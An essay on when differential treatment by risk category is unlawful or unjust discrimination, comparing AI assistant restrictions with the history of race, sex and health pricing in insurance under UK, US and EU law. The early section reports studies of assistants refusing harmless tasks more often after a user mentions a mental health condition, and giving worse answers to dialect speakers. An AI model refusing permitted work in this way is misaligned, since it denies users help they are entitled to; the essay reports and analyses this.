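# When Treating Users Differently by Risk Category Becomes Unlawful Discrimination

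## Risk categories, protected traits and the two legal forms of discrimination

Insurers sort people into risk categories, which are groups whose members they expect, on average, to suffer or cause more or less harm or cost than other people. Companies that run AI assistants have begun to do something similar. A person's category affects what they pay or what they get. Car insurers, for example, charge young drivers more than older ones but ignore hair colour, presumably because red-haired drivers are no riskier than brown-haired ones (Frees and Huang, *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, 2021). Most of this sorting is legal. Anti-discrimination law restricts it only for certain traits and in certain settings, and people disagree about whether those are the right ones.

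### One assistant, three users

This section uses the example of an AI assistant and three people who use it. The assistant is a composite, but companies, reporters and researchers have documented treatment similar to what each person receives. A restriction is anything the assistant withholds from a user, whether the whole service, a feature, a topic or the usual quality of an answer.

ChatGPT sometimes gives adults the version meant for teenagers. To decide who gets that version, OpenAI uses age prediction, software that estimates from behaviour and account data whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals including the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the account and how long the account has existed. Giving an adult date of birth at sign-up does not prevent the error. Misclassified adults keep their accounts but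 lose sexual, romantic and violent roleplay, may see less on other sensitive topics, and face some limits on features. They can restore the adult version by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teen version and that some considered the verification an invasion of privacy. These adults are false positives, people placed in a risk category to which they do not belong.

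Another user mentions having bipolar disorder, asks for help with an ordinary task, and gets a refusal. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which used a benchmark of 176 multi-step tasks, each with a harmless version. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, refused 27.8% of the harmless versions when given only the task, 38.1% when a few lines about the user's job and hobbies came first, and 46.0% when those lines ended with "I have a mental health condition." The biography alone therefore added about ten points, and the disclosure added about eight more. The disclosure had less effect on other models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 13.1% to 15.9%), and Yildirim calls the effects modest and not reliably significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The disclosure also didn't name a specific diagnosis. These results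 make it plausible that a model would refuse someone who mentions bipolar disorder, but they don't show how often that happens.

The last user writes in a dialect and gets vague or wrong answers. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) put 720 versions of ordinary shopping questions to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Compared with standard American English, Rufus gave significantly more "unsure" answers (requests for clarification, claims to lack the information) to Indian and Singaporean English, and more incorrect answers to those two dialects and African American English. Much of the problem came from a missing "is". Rufus answered wrongly 6% of the time when asked questions like "Is this jacket machine washable?" about a product on the page. When the auditors dropped the "is", as speakers of African American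 and Singaporean English often do, it searched for other products 69% of the time. The auditors call this a quality-of-service harm, meaning that the system does not work equally well for different people.

Users who write in dialect do not always get fewer answers, though. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) collected over 24,000 responses from two models that anyone can download. Refusals rose when the user stated in standard English that he was Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction came in African American or Singaporean English with no stated identity, and those answers were less sanitised. A dialect speaker may therefore get worse service from one system and freer service from another. The running case here follows the Rufus pattern.

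### Direct, indirect and statistical discrimination

In everyday speech "discrimination" is an accusation, but insurers use the word neutrally for any practice of treating different groups differently. Philosophers usually start from a narrower definition. Under the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, a person suffers a disadvantage because of a trait they have. Two refinements matter for the misclassified adult. First, the disadvantage can be local, so a woman whose employer sacks her for being a woman has suffered discrimination even if she then finds a better job. Likewise, some adults might count the lack of advertisements in OpenAI's teen version as a gain, but they have still lost the roleplay. Second, the trait can be imaginary, so an employer who sacks someone in the mistaken belief that they are a woman has still discriminated by sex.

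Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to the average of a group they belong to, because the average predicts something of interest. It does not require disliking anyone. A standard example is a careful nineteen-year-old who pays the young driver's premium. The insurer has the driver's age right, but the average for young drivers fits this one badly. An adult misclassified as a teenager is instead a false positive, because the adult is not in the group, even though the average may fit teenagers well.

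Britain's *Equality Act 2010* is a convenient text for explaining the two legal forms of discrimination because it defines them in full. It lists nine protected traits, which are characteristics on which the law restricts differential treatment: race, sex, disability, age, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership.

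Direct discrimination, under section 13, is treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected trait. US lawyers call it disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination, under section 19, involves a rule that applies to everybody but puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage compared with people who do not. The rule must also put the person complaining at that disadvantage. The provider then loses unless it can show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". US lawyers call this form disparate impact. A stock example is an employer who hires only people with a high-school diploma in a place where fewer Black than white people have finished high school.

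Statistical discrimination can be direct or indirect. A motor insurer that charges men more because men as a group cost more to insure discriminates directly. An insurer that charges by engine size may discriminate indirectly if men tend to drive cars with bigger engines, because engine size is then a proxy, a neutral signal that stands in for sex.

Whether a provider can defend a rule by justifying it depends on the form of discrimination and the protected trait. Under the British Act, a provider can always try to justify indirect discrimination. For direct discrimination, section 13 allows this defence only for age, though the Act has separate exceptions elsewhere. Section 15 also prohibits treating a disabled person unfavourably because of something that arises from the disability. The provider can try to justify this treatment too, and is not liable if it did not know of the disability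 and could not reasonably have known.

For the user with bipolar disorder, the form of discrimination depends on how the rule is worded. The condition is a disability under the Act if it has a substantial and long-term effect on daily activities. It still qualifies when medication controls the symptoms, if the effects would probably return without it. The *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026), from Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), illustrates this with depression. If the assistant's operator has a rule to decline financial tasks for anyone who discloses bipolar disorder, it treats the user less favourably because of the disability itself, and under section 13 it cannot justify this by showing a legitimate aim. If the rule is instead to decline large transfers for anyone who writes that they have not slept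 for four days and have found a way to get rich, a user in a manic episode may fall under it because of something the disorder caused. The user would then naturally claim under section 15, and the operator may argue that the rule is proportionate.

Dialect is not one of the nine protected traits. A speaker of Singaporean English would therefore have to claim indirect discrimination based on race, which in the Act includes nationality and ethnic or national origins. The argument would be that the assistant handles everyone's grammar in the same way, and that this puts people of Singaporean origin at a disadvantage. The Rufus audit would only partly support such a claim. Harvey and colleagues produced their dialect prompts with rule-based software, and they warn that results of this kind are evidence of bias against text written in a dialect, which does not by itself establish bias against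 the people who speak it.

### The same restriction, lawful here and unlawful there

Protection depends on the setting as well as the trait. Section 28 of the *Equality Act 2010* excludes age, for people under 18, from the part of the Act that covers services, so a teenager in the teen version of an assistant has no age claim in Britain under that part. An adult misclassified as a teenager has at least an arguable claim, because they have turned 18 and the wording of section 13 does not require the provider to have got their age right. The operator could answer that claim by justifying its system. Protecting minors is obviously a legitimate aim, so the argument would presumably be about how many adults the system misclassifies and how easily they can leave the teen version.

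A teenager's protection from age discrimination also depends on the setting. Private clubs and other associations with at least 25 members and a process for selecting them may not discriminate by age against members of any age, subject to exceptions. A shop can therefore turn away a seventeen-year-old for being seventeen without breaching the Act, but a chess club that did the same might have to defend itself. The EHRC code covers services "given for payment or not", so it makes no difference that many assistants are free. Courts must consider the code where it is relevant, although it is not binding by itself. According to Scottish Legal News' *EHRC code on single-sex spaces comes into force across Britain*, the code now applies in England, Wales and Scotland.

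Differences between countries can look perverse. *Discrimination and insurance* (Avraham, 2018) compares life insurance with employer pensions. Because women live longer on average, they cost less to cover with life insurance but more to provide with a pension. Life insurers in the European Union may not charge women less for this reason, while many US states allow it. The positions are reversed for employer pensions, where US law forbids charging women more or paying them smaller monthly benefits, and EU law leaves some room for it. Avraham leaves open whether these differences reflect a moral disagreement, a disagreement about how to apply shared principles, or just different markets and legal histories.

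### Unlawful and unjust

A restriction is unlawful if it breaches the law of the jurisdiction and unjust if it wrongs the person, a question courts do not decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two as separate fields, testing moral theories of discrimination against intuitions about right and wrong, and theories of anti-discrimination law against the legal rules. Some scholars think the purpose of the law is to prevent harm or serve other public policy goals. If so, there is no reason to expect unlawful and unjust discrimination to match perfectly.

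Lawful treatment can be unjust. Suppose a shopkeeper turns away a polite, paying seventeen-year-old only because he despises teenagers. The teenager has no age claim against the shop, though they might have had one against a club. The contempt is the same in both places, so if it is wrong in a club, it is also wrong in a shop.

The reverse case is harder to find, because people tend to think well of anti-discrimination law, but the user with bipolar disorder could be an example. Suppose the operator's blanket rule on disclosed diagnoses stops this user from emptying a savings account during a manic episode, and the user had previously asked friends to step in if that ever happened. Section 13 still gives the operator no defence. Plenty of people would say that the operator had done this user no injustice, whatever they thought of the rule as applied to everyone else. Any disagreement with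 them about the case would be about ethics, so citing section 13 would not settle it.

### What insurers mean by fair

In insurance "fair" has a technical sense. Actuarial fairness is the principle that each person's premium should equal the expected cost of that person's risk class, or, in Frees and Huang's paraphrase, that customers should pay for their own risk and only their own. Expected cost is the probability of a loss times its size. Take two groups of 1,000 people, all facing a possible loss of 10,000. In the low-risk group the chance of the loss in a given year is 2%, in the high-risk group 5%. Leaving aside expenses and profit, the fair premiums are:

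- low risk: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200
- high risk: 0.05 × 10,000 = 500

An insurer that charges everyone the same must collect 350 from each of its 2,000 customers to cover the expected 700,000 in claims. The low-risk customers then pay 150 more than their expected cost, and the high-risk customers pay 150 less.

US insurance regulators use the term "unfair discrimination" in a way that misleads outsiders. Under the model law of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which drafts standards for states to adopt, unfair discrimination exists when price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". By that standard, the uniform price of 350 is suspect because people with unequal risks pay the same amount, and the split into 200 and 500 is fair. The split would remain fair in this sense even if the two groups were men and women, or two races.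 The moral dispute over actuarial fairness is about whether it is fair in any other sense.

Insurers also have a practical argument for separate prices, which is adverse selection: when customers know their own risk and the insurer does not know it, or may not use it, the people most eager to buy are those who expect to claim. At 350, a low-risk customer pays 350 for cover worth 200 on average. Some will pay that for peace of mind. Others will leave, and the price has to rise for whoever remains. If a share *s* of the low-risk group stays and the whole high-risk group does, the break-even premium is

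(200*s* + 500) / (*s* + 1).

With everyone insured, the premium is 350. If half of the low-risk group leaves, it rises to 400. If the higher price drives out more of them, until only a fifth of the original low-risk group is left, it rises to 450. If those leave too, it reaches 500, completing what economists call a death spiral. The high-risk customers then pay exactly what they would have paid under separate prices, and the low-risk customers have no insurance.

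The spiral is possible but not inevitable. It never starts if every low-risk customer values certainty enough to pay 350, and a state can block it by making the insurance compulsory. How far it would run in a given market depends on how many people leave at each price, which has to be determined from data.

The adverse selection argument also depends on a pool whose price follows the risk of its members, and an assistant has no such pool. If the assistant helps the user with bipolar disorder, the cost of any harm or lawsuit might eventually raise everyone's subscription price, but low-risk users will not cancel to escape a subsidy they cannot see. Adverse selection is therefore a weak reason for an operator to restrict a user, though preventing harm or limiting its own liability may be good reasons.

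## Race and sex in insurance pricing

American life insurers began charging Black customers more than white ones in 1881. They could defend this under the actuarial standard of fairness because Black Americans did die younger. *Relative Mortality Amongst White and Colored Races* (1882) reports that 45.47 per 1,000 Black residents of Savannah, Georgia, died in 1880, compared with 19.85 per 1,000 white residents. The city's mayor blamed bad hygiene and neglect of the sick. *Equations and Inequality*, Lynch's book review for actuaries, gives a more plausible cause: most Black Americans of the time had lived in slavery or had parents who had, and the hardship shortened their lives.

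### Race-based life insurance

Prudential and Metropolitan Life sold "industrial" insurance, small policies that paid for a last illness and a burial. Agents collected the premiums door to door, a few cents a week. According to Heen (2009), in *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates*, both companies at first sold these policies to Black and white customers on the same terms. In March 1881 Prudential's secretary told agents that Black adults would now get a third less cover for the same weekly premium, and that the premium for Black children would rise to five cents. For adults, this raised the price per dollar of cover by 50%. Metropolitan made the same cut in cover for Black adults later that year.

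In 1884 Massachusetts forbade life insurers to vary premiums or benefits by race. An insurer that turned down a Black applicant had to supply, on request, a doctor's certificate that the reason was health and not colour. At least six more states had passed similar laws by 1902. These states could regulate the price of a policy but could not make insurers seek Black customers. Most companies told their agents not to seek Black business in those states, and Prudential stopped seeking it anywhere.

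Metropolitan's response was less blunt. It kept charging Black customers higher rates where the law allowed, required a full medical examination of every Black applicant, and returned to equal premiums in 1894. In 1907, after new mortality tables came out, it divided its policies into "standard" and "substandard". A Black customer could still get a standard policy at the same price as a white customer, but the agent earned no commission on the sale and so had a reason not to offer it.

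Frederick Hoffman, Prudential's statistician, made the best-known defence of race pricing in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896). According to Heen, he found that Black mortality was nearly twice white mortality at most ages, attributed this to innate racial traits, and concluded that neither charity nor public programmes could change it. *Race and Mortality* (1902), a medical notice, reports that he called granting equal rates "the height of folly".

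Hoffman's death rates may well have been right, but they could not show that the cause was innate. Other people at the time explained similar figures differently. *The Decadence of the Negro*, an 1897 notice that is otherwise nostalgic about slavery, puts poverty and overcrowding first. Hoffman later tied cancer and tuberculosis in the general population to social conditions, but he did not extend that explanation to Black mortality. Even if his biological claims had been refuted, the actuarial argument for the price would have remained, because it needs only a difference in expected cost, whether that difference comes from genes, slums or slavery.

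A better objection to the insurers is that they priced some mortality gaps and ignored others. Metropolitan's own records for 1911 to 1916 show that at ages 35 to 44, the death rate was 72% higher for white men than for white women, and 20% higher for Black men than for white men. Yet the industrial insurers charged white men and white women the same, and Heen concludes that they treated white men as the norm for standard pricing. The racial gap was real, and it was much larger among the young (more than double at ages 15 to 24), but there was no reason in the data to price by race and not by sex.

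Race-based pricing ended slowly, and the mortality gap between Black and white people outlasted it. According to a 1939 report to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, Black mortality among industrial policyholders was still 83% above white mortality. Metropolitan nonetheless began equalising benefits in 1948, and in the early 1960s the industry adopted a mortality table that combined the races. Heen credits the collapse of scientific racism after the Second World War, pressure from civil rights groups and changes in the market. Longer lifespans also helped, because companies could equalise rates while cutting them for everyone. In a 1988 survey, 22 companies said they were still collecting race-based premiums on policies sold earlier. In 2000 the insurer American General agreed to pay $206 million in restitution, mainly to Black policyholders in five southern states, some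 of whom had still been paying up to a third more than white customers earlier that year.

### "Unfair discrimination" in state law

The Massachusetts statute named race, but most state insurance law forbade only "unfair discrimination". Avraham quotes the usual definition, which is discrimination "between individuals of the same class and essentially the same hazard". This rule does not specify which classes an insurer may create, so if women form a class, a woman can complain only that she paid more than other women. Many statutes also exempt differences that rest on "sound actuarial principles", though Avraham says no one really knows what those principles are.

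The states kept control of insurance pricing because Congress left it to them. In 1868 the Supreme Court held that an insurance policy was not a transaction in commerce, which kept insurance outside federal regulation. The Court reversed that position in 1944. In response, Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act the next year, under which a federal statute does not displace state insurance law unless it specifically concerns insurance. Congress banned sex discrimination in employment, housing and credit in the 1960s and 1970s, but according to *Gendered Market Devices* (2024), no federal statute stopped insurers from charging men and women different prices until the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which did so for health insurance.

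The resulting state laws follow no obvious principle. Avraham, who surveyed them with Kyle Logue and Daniel Schwarcz in 2014, reports that Montana flatly banned pricing by sex while California required it. States regulated discrimination more heavily in car and property insurance than in health, life or disability insurance. Before 2010, health insurers could consider an applicant's sex but not race. Some courts upheld car insurance rates that varied by age and sex unless the rates were actuarially unsound, while others forbade such rates. Some courts also let life or home insurers charge Black customers more because the statistics supported it.

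### Manhart and Norris

American women who objected to sex-based pensions therefore sued their employers. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension fund. Because the average woman would draw her pension for longer, the department deducted 14.84% more from a woman's pay than from a comparable man's. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this breached Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination.

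Writing for the majority, Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that women live longer on average but relied on the wording of Title VII, which protects "any individual". Many of the women who worked for the department would die sooner than the average man. They had received smaller paychecks throughout their careers because of their sex and would get no compensating benefit in retirement. Stevens wrote that even a true generalisation about a class is "an insufficient reason for disqualifying an individual" whom it does not fit.

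The department replied that it was charging for longevity, not for sex. Stevens pointed out that sex was the only factor it had used to calculate the 14.84%. The department also objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court answered that in group insurance the better risks always subsidise the poorer ones, as healthy employees do for ill ones and unmarried employees for married ones. It added that actuaries could surely find differences in life expectancy between races too, and that Congress had treated race and sex alike. Stevens also noted that separate tables are easily read as showing an innate difference between the sexes, when a good part of the gap might come from men's heavier smoking. Hoffman had likewise treated racial differences in mortality as innate.

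Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, joined by Justice William Rehnquist. Burger argued that a woman who applies for heavy labour can show that she is strong, but no employee can show in advance when she will die. He thought employers should be free to rely on sound statistics when nobody can assess the individual. Justice Harry Blackmun, who joined the judgment but not Stevens's reasoning, called life expectancy a "nonstigmatizing" factor and thought it unrealistic to demand individual analysis in insurance.

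The ruling left a large gap, because an employer could still give every retiree the same sum and let each buy an annuity, a monthly payment for life, on the open market. Insurers used sex-based tables, so a woman would still get a smaller pension than a man. Burger found this anomalous. It is anomalous ethically, but Title VII governs employers, and an employer that gives equal sums has treated its employees equally.

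Arizona let state employees set aside part of their wages for retirement, when they could take a lump sum, payments for a fixed period, or an annuity from an insurer the state had chosen. Every insurer it chose used tables that sorted people of the same age by sex alone and ignored smoking, weight and medical history. Nathalie Norris, one of the employees, was setting aside $199.50 a month. Education Week (1983) reported her lawyer's complaint that the plan offered women $34 a month less than men. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), five of the nine justices held that paying women less was just as unlawful as charging them more.

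Arizona had argued that the annuities were worth the same. A made-up example shows what it meant. A man and a woman each retire with 108,000. The average man then lives 180 months and the average woman 216. Leaving interest aside, the insurer can pay him 600 a month and her 500:

- man: 600 × 180 = 108,000
- woman: 500 × 216 = 108,000

Justice Thurgood Marshall answered that the two values are equal only if the insurer may use a woman's sex to predict how long she will live, which was the question in dispute. In the example, a woman who dies after 180 months has collected 90,000, while a man who dies in the same month has collected 108,000. Marshall replied to Burger's point about what nobody can know in advance by arguing that employers cannot test for every job skill before hiring either, yet Title VII would still not let them use race or sex instead.

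Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, argued that because insurers can predict deaths only in groups, a focus on the individual "has little relevance to the business of insurance". He noted that most states, including Arizona, regarded sound sex-based tables as consistent with their bans on unfair discrimination, and argued that under the McCarran-Ferguson Act courts should not presume that Congress had overridden such laws. Marshall replied that no insurer was a defendant and that insurers remained free to sell sex-based annuities. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, stressed that the case concerned only employment. In her view, an employer that pays equal wages is not to blame if local shops charge women more than men, and the question of whether to ban the use of sex in all insurance belonged to Congress, which was then debating it.

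### Test-Achats

The European Union's ban on pricing by sex applies to insurers themselves. A 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services provided that the use of sex as an actuarial factor "must not result in differences in individuals' premiums and benefits". Article 5(2) let member states opt out where relevant and accurate statistics supported the difference. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the Belgian law that used this opt-out for life insurance. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared Article 5(2) invalid.

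The Court of Justice's reasoning was narrower than that in Manhart. It held that EU legislators had made unisex premiums their goal and had treated men and women as being in comparable situations. An opt-out with no end date let member states defeat that goal indefinitely, which was incompatible with the equality provisions of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court did not hold that a true average can never justify a price difference. Because its argument rests on consistency with the legislators' own goal, it seems to leave open whether they could lawfully have chosen a different goal at the start.

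Since the ruling took effect on 21 December 2012, a man and a woman who are identical in every other rating factor must pay the same premium (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026, *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*). Insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex, such as the power of a car or the distance driven, but the European Commission's guidelines require each factor to affect risk in its own right. An insurer may not charge more for something that tends to identify men but has no bearing on claims.

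Avraham lists several other gaps in the ban, including policies for conditions that only one sex gets, such as prostate cancer, and employer pensions, which fall under a different directive. Insurers can still use age and disability as rating factors. They can also still estimate costs by sex for internal purposes. Denuit and colleagues distinguish the commercial premium, which the customer pays, from the technical premium, which is the insurer's private best estimate, and note that sex generally still affects the technical premium in the EU. A European insurer may therefore know quite precisely which customers the ban causes it to undercharge or overcharge.

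### Who pays under a unisex rule

A unisex rule shifts money between men and women, and how much each person gains or loses depends on the mix of people in the pool. The figures in Manhart make a good illustration. Set a man's contribution at 100 and a woman's at 114.84, and assume that everyone earns the same and that the surcharge matched the real difference in cost. The single rate that raises the same total is

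(10,000 × 100 + 2,000 × 114.84) / 12,000 = 102.47.

Under the single rate, men pay about 2.5% more than before, and women about 10.8% less. The change is larger for the smaller group, so with 2,000 men and 10,000 women, the single rate would be 112.37, and men would pay 12.4% more while women would pay only 2.2% less. The U.S. Supreme Court made a related point about the trial court's order that the department refund the whole surcharge. Under a single table, the women would have paid somewhat more than the men had been paying.

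In life insurance, the shift goes the other way because women cost less to insure, so a single price makes them pay more than they would under separate tables. A unisex rule guarantees equal prices, but whether that helps women depends on the product.

Powell's dissent in Norris includes US Department of Labor forecasts of the cost of equal pension benefits. Equal benefits would cost at least $85 million to $93 million a year if employers could use one averaged table. The cost would be $428 million to $676 million if they had to raise women's benefits to the men's level. O'Connor read the law as allowing the averaged table, so the lower range is the better guide to what the ruling required. That amount was small for the pension system as a whole. In Manhart, the Court had put pension reserves at over $400 billion and growing by almost $50 billion a year, and $93 million is under 0.2% of that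 growth.

Powell also worried that employers would stop offering annuities, as Arizona had done after losing in the court of appeals. Marshall named two insurers that already sold annuities on equal terms, which suggests that Arizona had alternatives.

Men and women can pay different average premiums even when an insurer charges otherwise identical men and women the same price. Suppose a car insurer charges 400 for low mileage and 600 for high mileage, and 70% of its male customers but only 30% of its female customers have high mileage. Men pay 540 on average and women pay 460, although the insurer never asks anyone's sex. A gap in average premiums after the ban took effect in December 2012 therefore does not prove that insurers were evading it. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether each rating factor predicts claims among men and among women separately.

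### A right to be treated as an individual

Any forecast about a person relies on what happened to other people who resemble them. Norris's lawyer, Amy Jo Gittler, told the justices that "we must treat individuals as individuals, not as group statistics", as Education Week reported, but no insurer could do this if it means ignoring groups altogether. If Arizona's insurers had added smoking, weight and family history to their tables, they would still have been using groups, only smaller ones. Even a driver's own crash record predicts future crashes only because people with similar records have tended to crash again. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued more generally in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that seemingly individual decisions usually rest on unnoticed generalisations.

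The remedy in Norris also relies on a group average. A unisex table pays a 65-year-old woman according to the average for all 65-year-olds, which fits her badly too if she dies at 66. The Court replaced the average for women with the average for everyone, and it is hard to see how using a larger group treats her more as an individual. If there is a right here, it must be more modest than a right to be treated as an individual.

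The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this view, Arizona's insurers can be faulted for considering sex but ignoring smoking. But an insurer that considered sex along with all the other relevant information would meet the standard. Following a unisex rule would make it do worse by that standard, because it would have to discard relevant information. This is a sensible reading of the phrase, but it cannot support Manhart.

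Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) connects the right to be treated as an individual with autonomy. People who judge us should give reasonable weight to what we have made of our own lives and not assume that our group settles what we will choose. This explains why a crash record seems a fairer basis for a premium than sex does, although both are statistical: the record reflects how the person has driven. On this view, a woman who smoked heavily for forty years can also complain if she receives a smaller annuity because women tend to live longer. A woman who never smoked has less reason to complain, as does anyone whose insurer weighs their habits properly and then uses sex to account for the remaining difference. Eidelson's account therefore limits how an insurer may use sex but does not obviously rule it out.

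Schauer's own answer is the most convincing of these for race. He accepts that generalising is unavoidable but objects to particular generalisations. Heen cites him for the idea that the anti-discrimination principle is itself a generalisation, and that its more important function is to prohibit inferences that appear statistically sound. A ban on race-based tables will sometimes exclude an accurate prediction, but legislators can accept that loss because of how people have misused racial predictions over many cases. The life insurers' record is good evidence of this misuse. They based prices on the mortality gap between Black and white people while ignoring a large gap between white men and white women, and when states outlawed the racial price difference, they stopped seeking Black customers. A ban also has a justification that does not depend on misuse. Slavery and segregation had helped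 cause the higher Black mortality, so the higher premiums charged Black families for harm that others had done to them.

Neither reason carries over neatly to sex. Women's longer lives are not an injury, and women gain from sex-based tables in life insurance but lose from them in pensions. Employers long judged women as a class, which may justify the strict rule Congress set for employment, but it is weaker support for a ban across all private insurance. Defenders of the wider ban can argue that nobody chooses their sex, but nobody chooses their age either, and insurers price by age almost everywhere. Frees and Huang suggest that people may tolerate age-based pricing because everyone is young at one time and old at another. Most people stay in the same sex category for life, although a woman who buys both life insurance and an annuity will gain from sex-based pricing on the first and lose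 on the second.

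## Illness, disability and genes: when may an insurer refuse or charge more?

In the 1980s nearly all American health insurers refused to cover people who had AIDS, and some also refused people who carried HIV but were not yet ill. A 1988 survey by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that 86% of commercial insurers screened applicants for HIV infection, and that about half tested some or all of them (cited in Daniels, 1990, *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*). None of the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans tested applicants, but 73% screened them with questionnaires about their history. Some insurers tried to identify gay applicants. In an "AIDS profile", one company urged its agents to set aside applications from single men in jobs that took little physical exertion, such as hairdressing and antique dealing.

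Many Americans got health insurance through an employer, so a person who became too ill to work could lose both their job and their insurance, then find that no insurer would sell them a new policy. Public hospitals bore much of the cost.

### The argument from actuarial fairness

Some of the insurers' defenders justified these refusals as a matter of fairness, not just good business. In a 1987 law review article, Clifford and Iuculano argued that insurers have a "responsibility" to set premiums that match each policyholder's risk, and that a ban on HIV testing would be unfair to low-risk customers. The philosopher Daniels points out that this is a much stronger claim than saying insurers *may* sort people by risk. If fairness requires the sorting, there is no need to ask whether a health system that leaves sick people uninsured is just.

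A premium can be actuarially fair in a purely descriptive sense, meaning that it matches the expected cost. To get from there to a moral conclusion, Daniels says, the insurers need an argument like this:

1. Any difference between individuals, including a difference in proneness to disease, is one of a person's assets.
2. People are entitled to gain from any of their assets.
3. Social arrangements are just only if they respect that entitlement.
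4. Therefore people are entitled to an insurance market in which they can gain from being at low risk.

On this view, a single price of 350 in the earlier pool, with expected costs of 200 and 500, would take 150 from each low-risk customer without consent. Daniels thinks a libertarian such as Robert Nozick could accept that.

He attacks the second step. Almost nobody believes people are entitled to gain from every trait a market happens to reward. Race and sex are the obvious exceptions, and in Manhart the Supreme Court had already refused to let men pay less for pensions because they die younger on average. Talent is more contested, but most countries tax high earners partly to help people with less marketable abilities. Most of the world's health systems do not let people profit from being at low risk of disease.

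Insurers did not follow the principle of actuarial fairness consistently either. It might require them to discover every relevant risk, or at least to use all the information available, but they used information when it was profitable. People were then entitled to gain from whichever differences insurers could profit from using, which Daniels thinks is too arbitrary to be a basic principle of justice. Legislators had often overridden the principle too. Some states made insurers accept high-risk drivers, and nine had set up pools for people whom health insurers would not cover.

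A committed libertarian could answer that popular opinion and state legislatures are both wrong. Daniels concedes that showing a premise to be controversial does not refute it, so he also argues that disease and disability limit what people can do with their talents. Health care protects normal functioning, and therefore protects fair equality of opportunity. If a society owes its members that equality, it must not let their risk of illness or their income decide whether they get care, and the healthy will have to subsidise the sick.

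On this account, actuarial fairness is only a matter of bookkeeping. A just country could still let private insurers charge low-risk customers 200, provided that it covered everyone else. If the state charged high-risk customers 350 and raised the missing 150 by taxing the low-risk group, each low-risk person would pay 200 in premium and 150 in tax, the same total as under the single price. Daniels prefers an income tax, which would divide the cost differently, but the healthy as a group would still contribute.

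The harder case for Daniels is risk that people bring on themselves, since equality of opportunity may not require anyone to pay for another person's recklessness. He replies that many people who had AIDS in 1990 caught HIV before anyone knew how it spread, and that class, education and culture strongly predict risky behaviour. He also suspects that talk of responsibility masked hostility to gay men and drug users. The history of smoking gives him some support. According to *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2023), researchers knew by the 1960s that smoking substantially shortened lives, but life insurers did not widely charge smokers more until the 1980s, when smoking had become less respectable. This suggests that insurers' willingness to hold people responsible depended on something besides death rates, though it doesn't prove that smokers lack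 control over smoking.

Daniels's argument is persuasive for health insurance but hard to extend much further, since a policy on a yacht, for example, does not protect anyone's normal functioning. He does not blame insurers very much, because he thinks guaranteeing access to care is society's job and private firms were responding to the incentives society had given them. He does fault them for lobbying against reform.

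### Defences of underwriting

Underwriting means deciding whom to insure and at what price. The case for it begins with the benefits of pooling risk. Landes (2013), in *The Normative Foundations of (Social) Insurance*, imagines ten merchants who each have a one-in-ten chance of losing a $1,000 shipment. Alone, each has to keep at least $1,000 in reserve. If each puts $100 into a common fund, it can replace the one shipment they expect to lose, and each ends up with $900. The merchants lose as much cargo as before, but all of them are better off because they can plan. Real pools have to be much larger, because with only ten ships, two or more would sink in about a quarter of the years and the fund would run short.

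If an eleventh merchant joins whose ship sinks half the time, the expected loss rises from $1,000 to $1,500, and an equal contribution rises from $100 to about $136. The first ten merchants each pay about $36 more but are no more secure than before. They may be willing to do that for a friend, but not for their own benefit. If the newcomer pays $500 instead, all eleven can still gain from pooling.

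In *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting*, the philosopher Joseph Heath rejects the three main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust. He also rejects the two main arguments on the other side, because they would give insurers more freedom than businesses have in most other transactions. He defends a limited right to underwrite, under which risk classification is legitimate in principle but the law may depart from it where other important social goods are at stake.

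Heath and Daniels disagree less than they seem to. Heath's argument does not depend on the claim Daniels refutes, that insurers are obliged to exclude people at high risk, and access to medical care is a plausible example of an important social good. They differ over who bears the burden of proof. Heath thinks a critic of risk-based car insurance must say which social good the practice damages, while Daniels asks the defender to show that the market as a whole is a fair way of deciding which differences between people should count. For car insurance, Heath's approach seems more reasonable, since a driver who pays more than average usually has other ways to get what justice requires.

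Landes doubts that the actuarial rule settles what is fair, but he also criticises Daniels, arguing that insurance is not redistributive by nature. In his view, a strictly actuarial scheme protects people against bad luck but leaves existing inequalities in place, so anyone who wants insurance to promote equality must bring in that goal from outside. In *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, Landes (2015) asks in what sense the actuarial rule is about fairness at all. According to Fröhlich and Williamson, he traces the rule to Aristotle's principle of treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Heras, Pradier and Teira also trace actuarial fairness, first formalised in the sixteenth century, to this principle.

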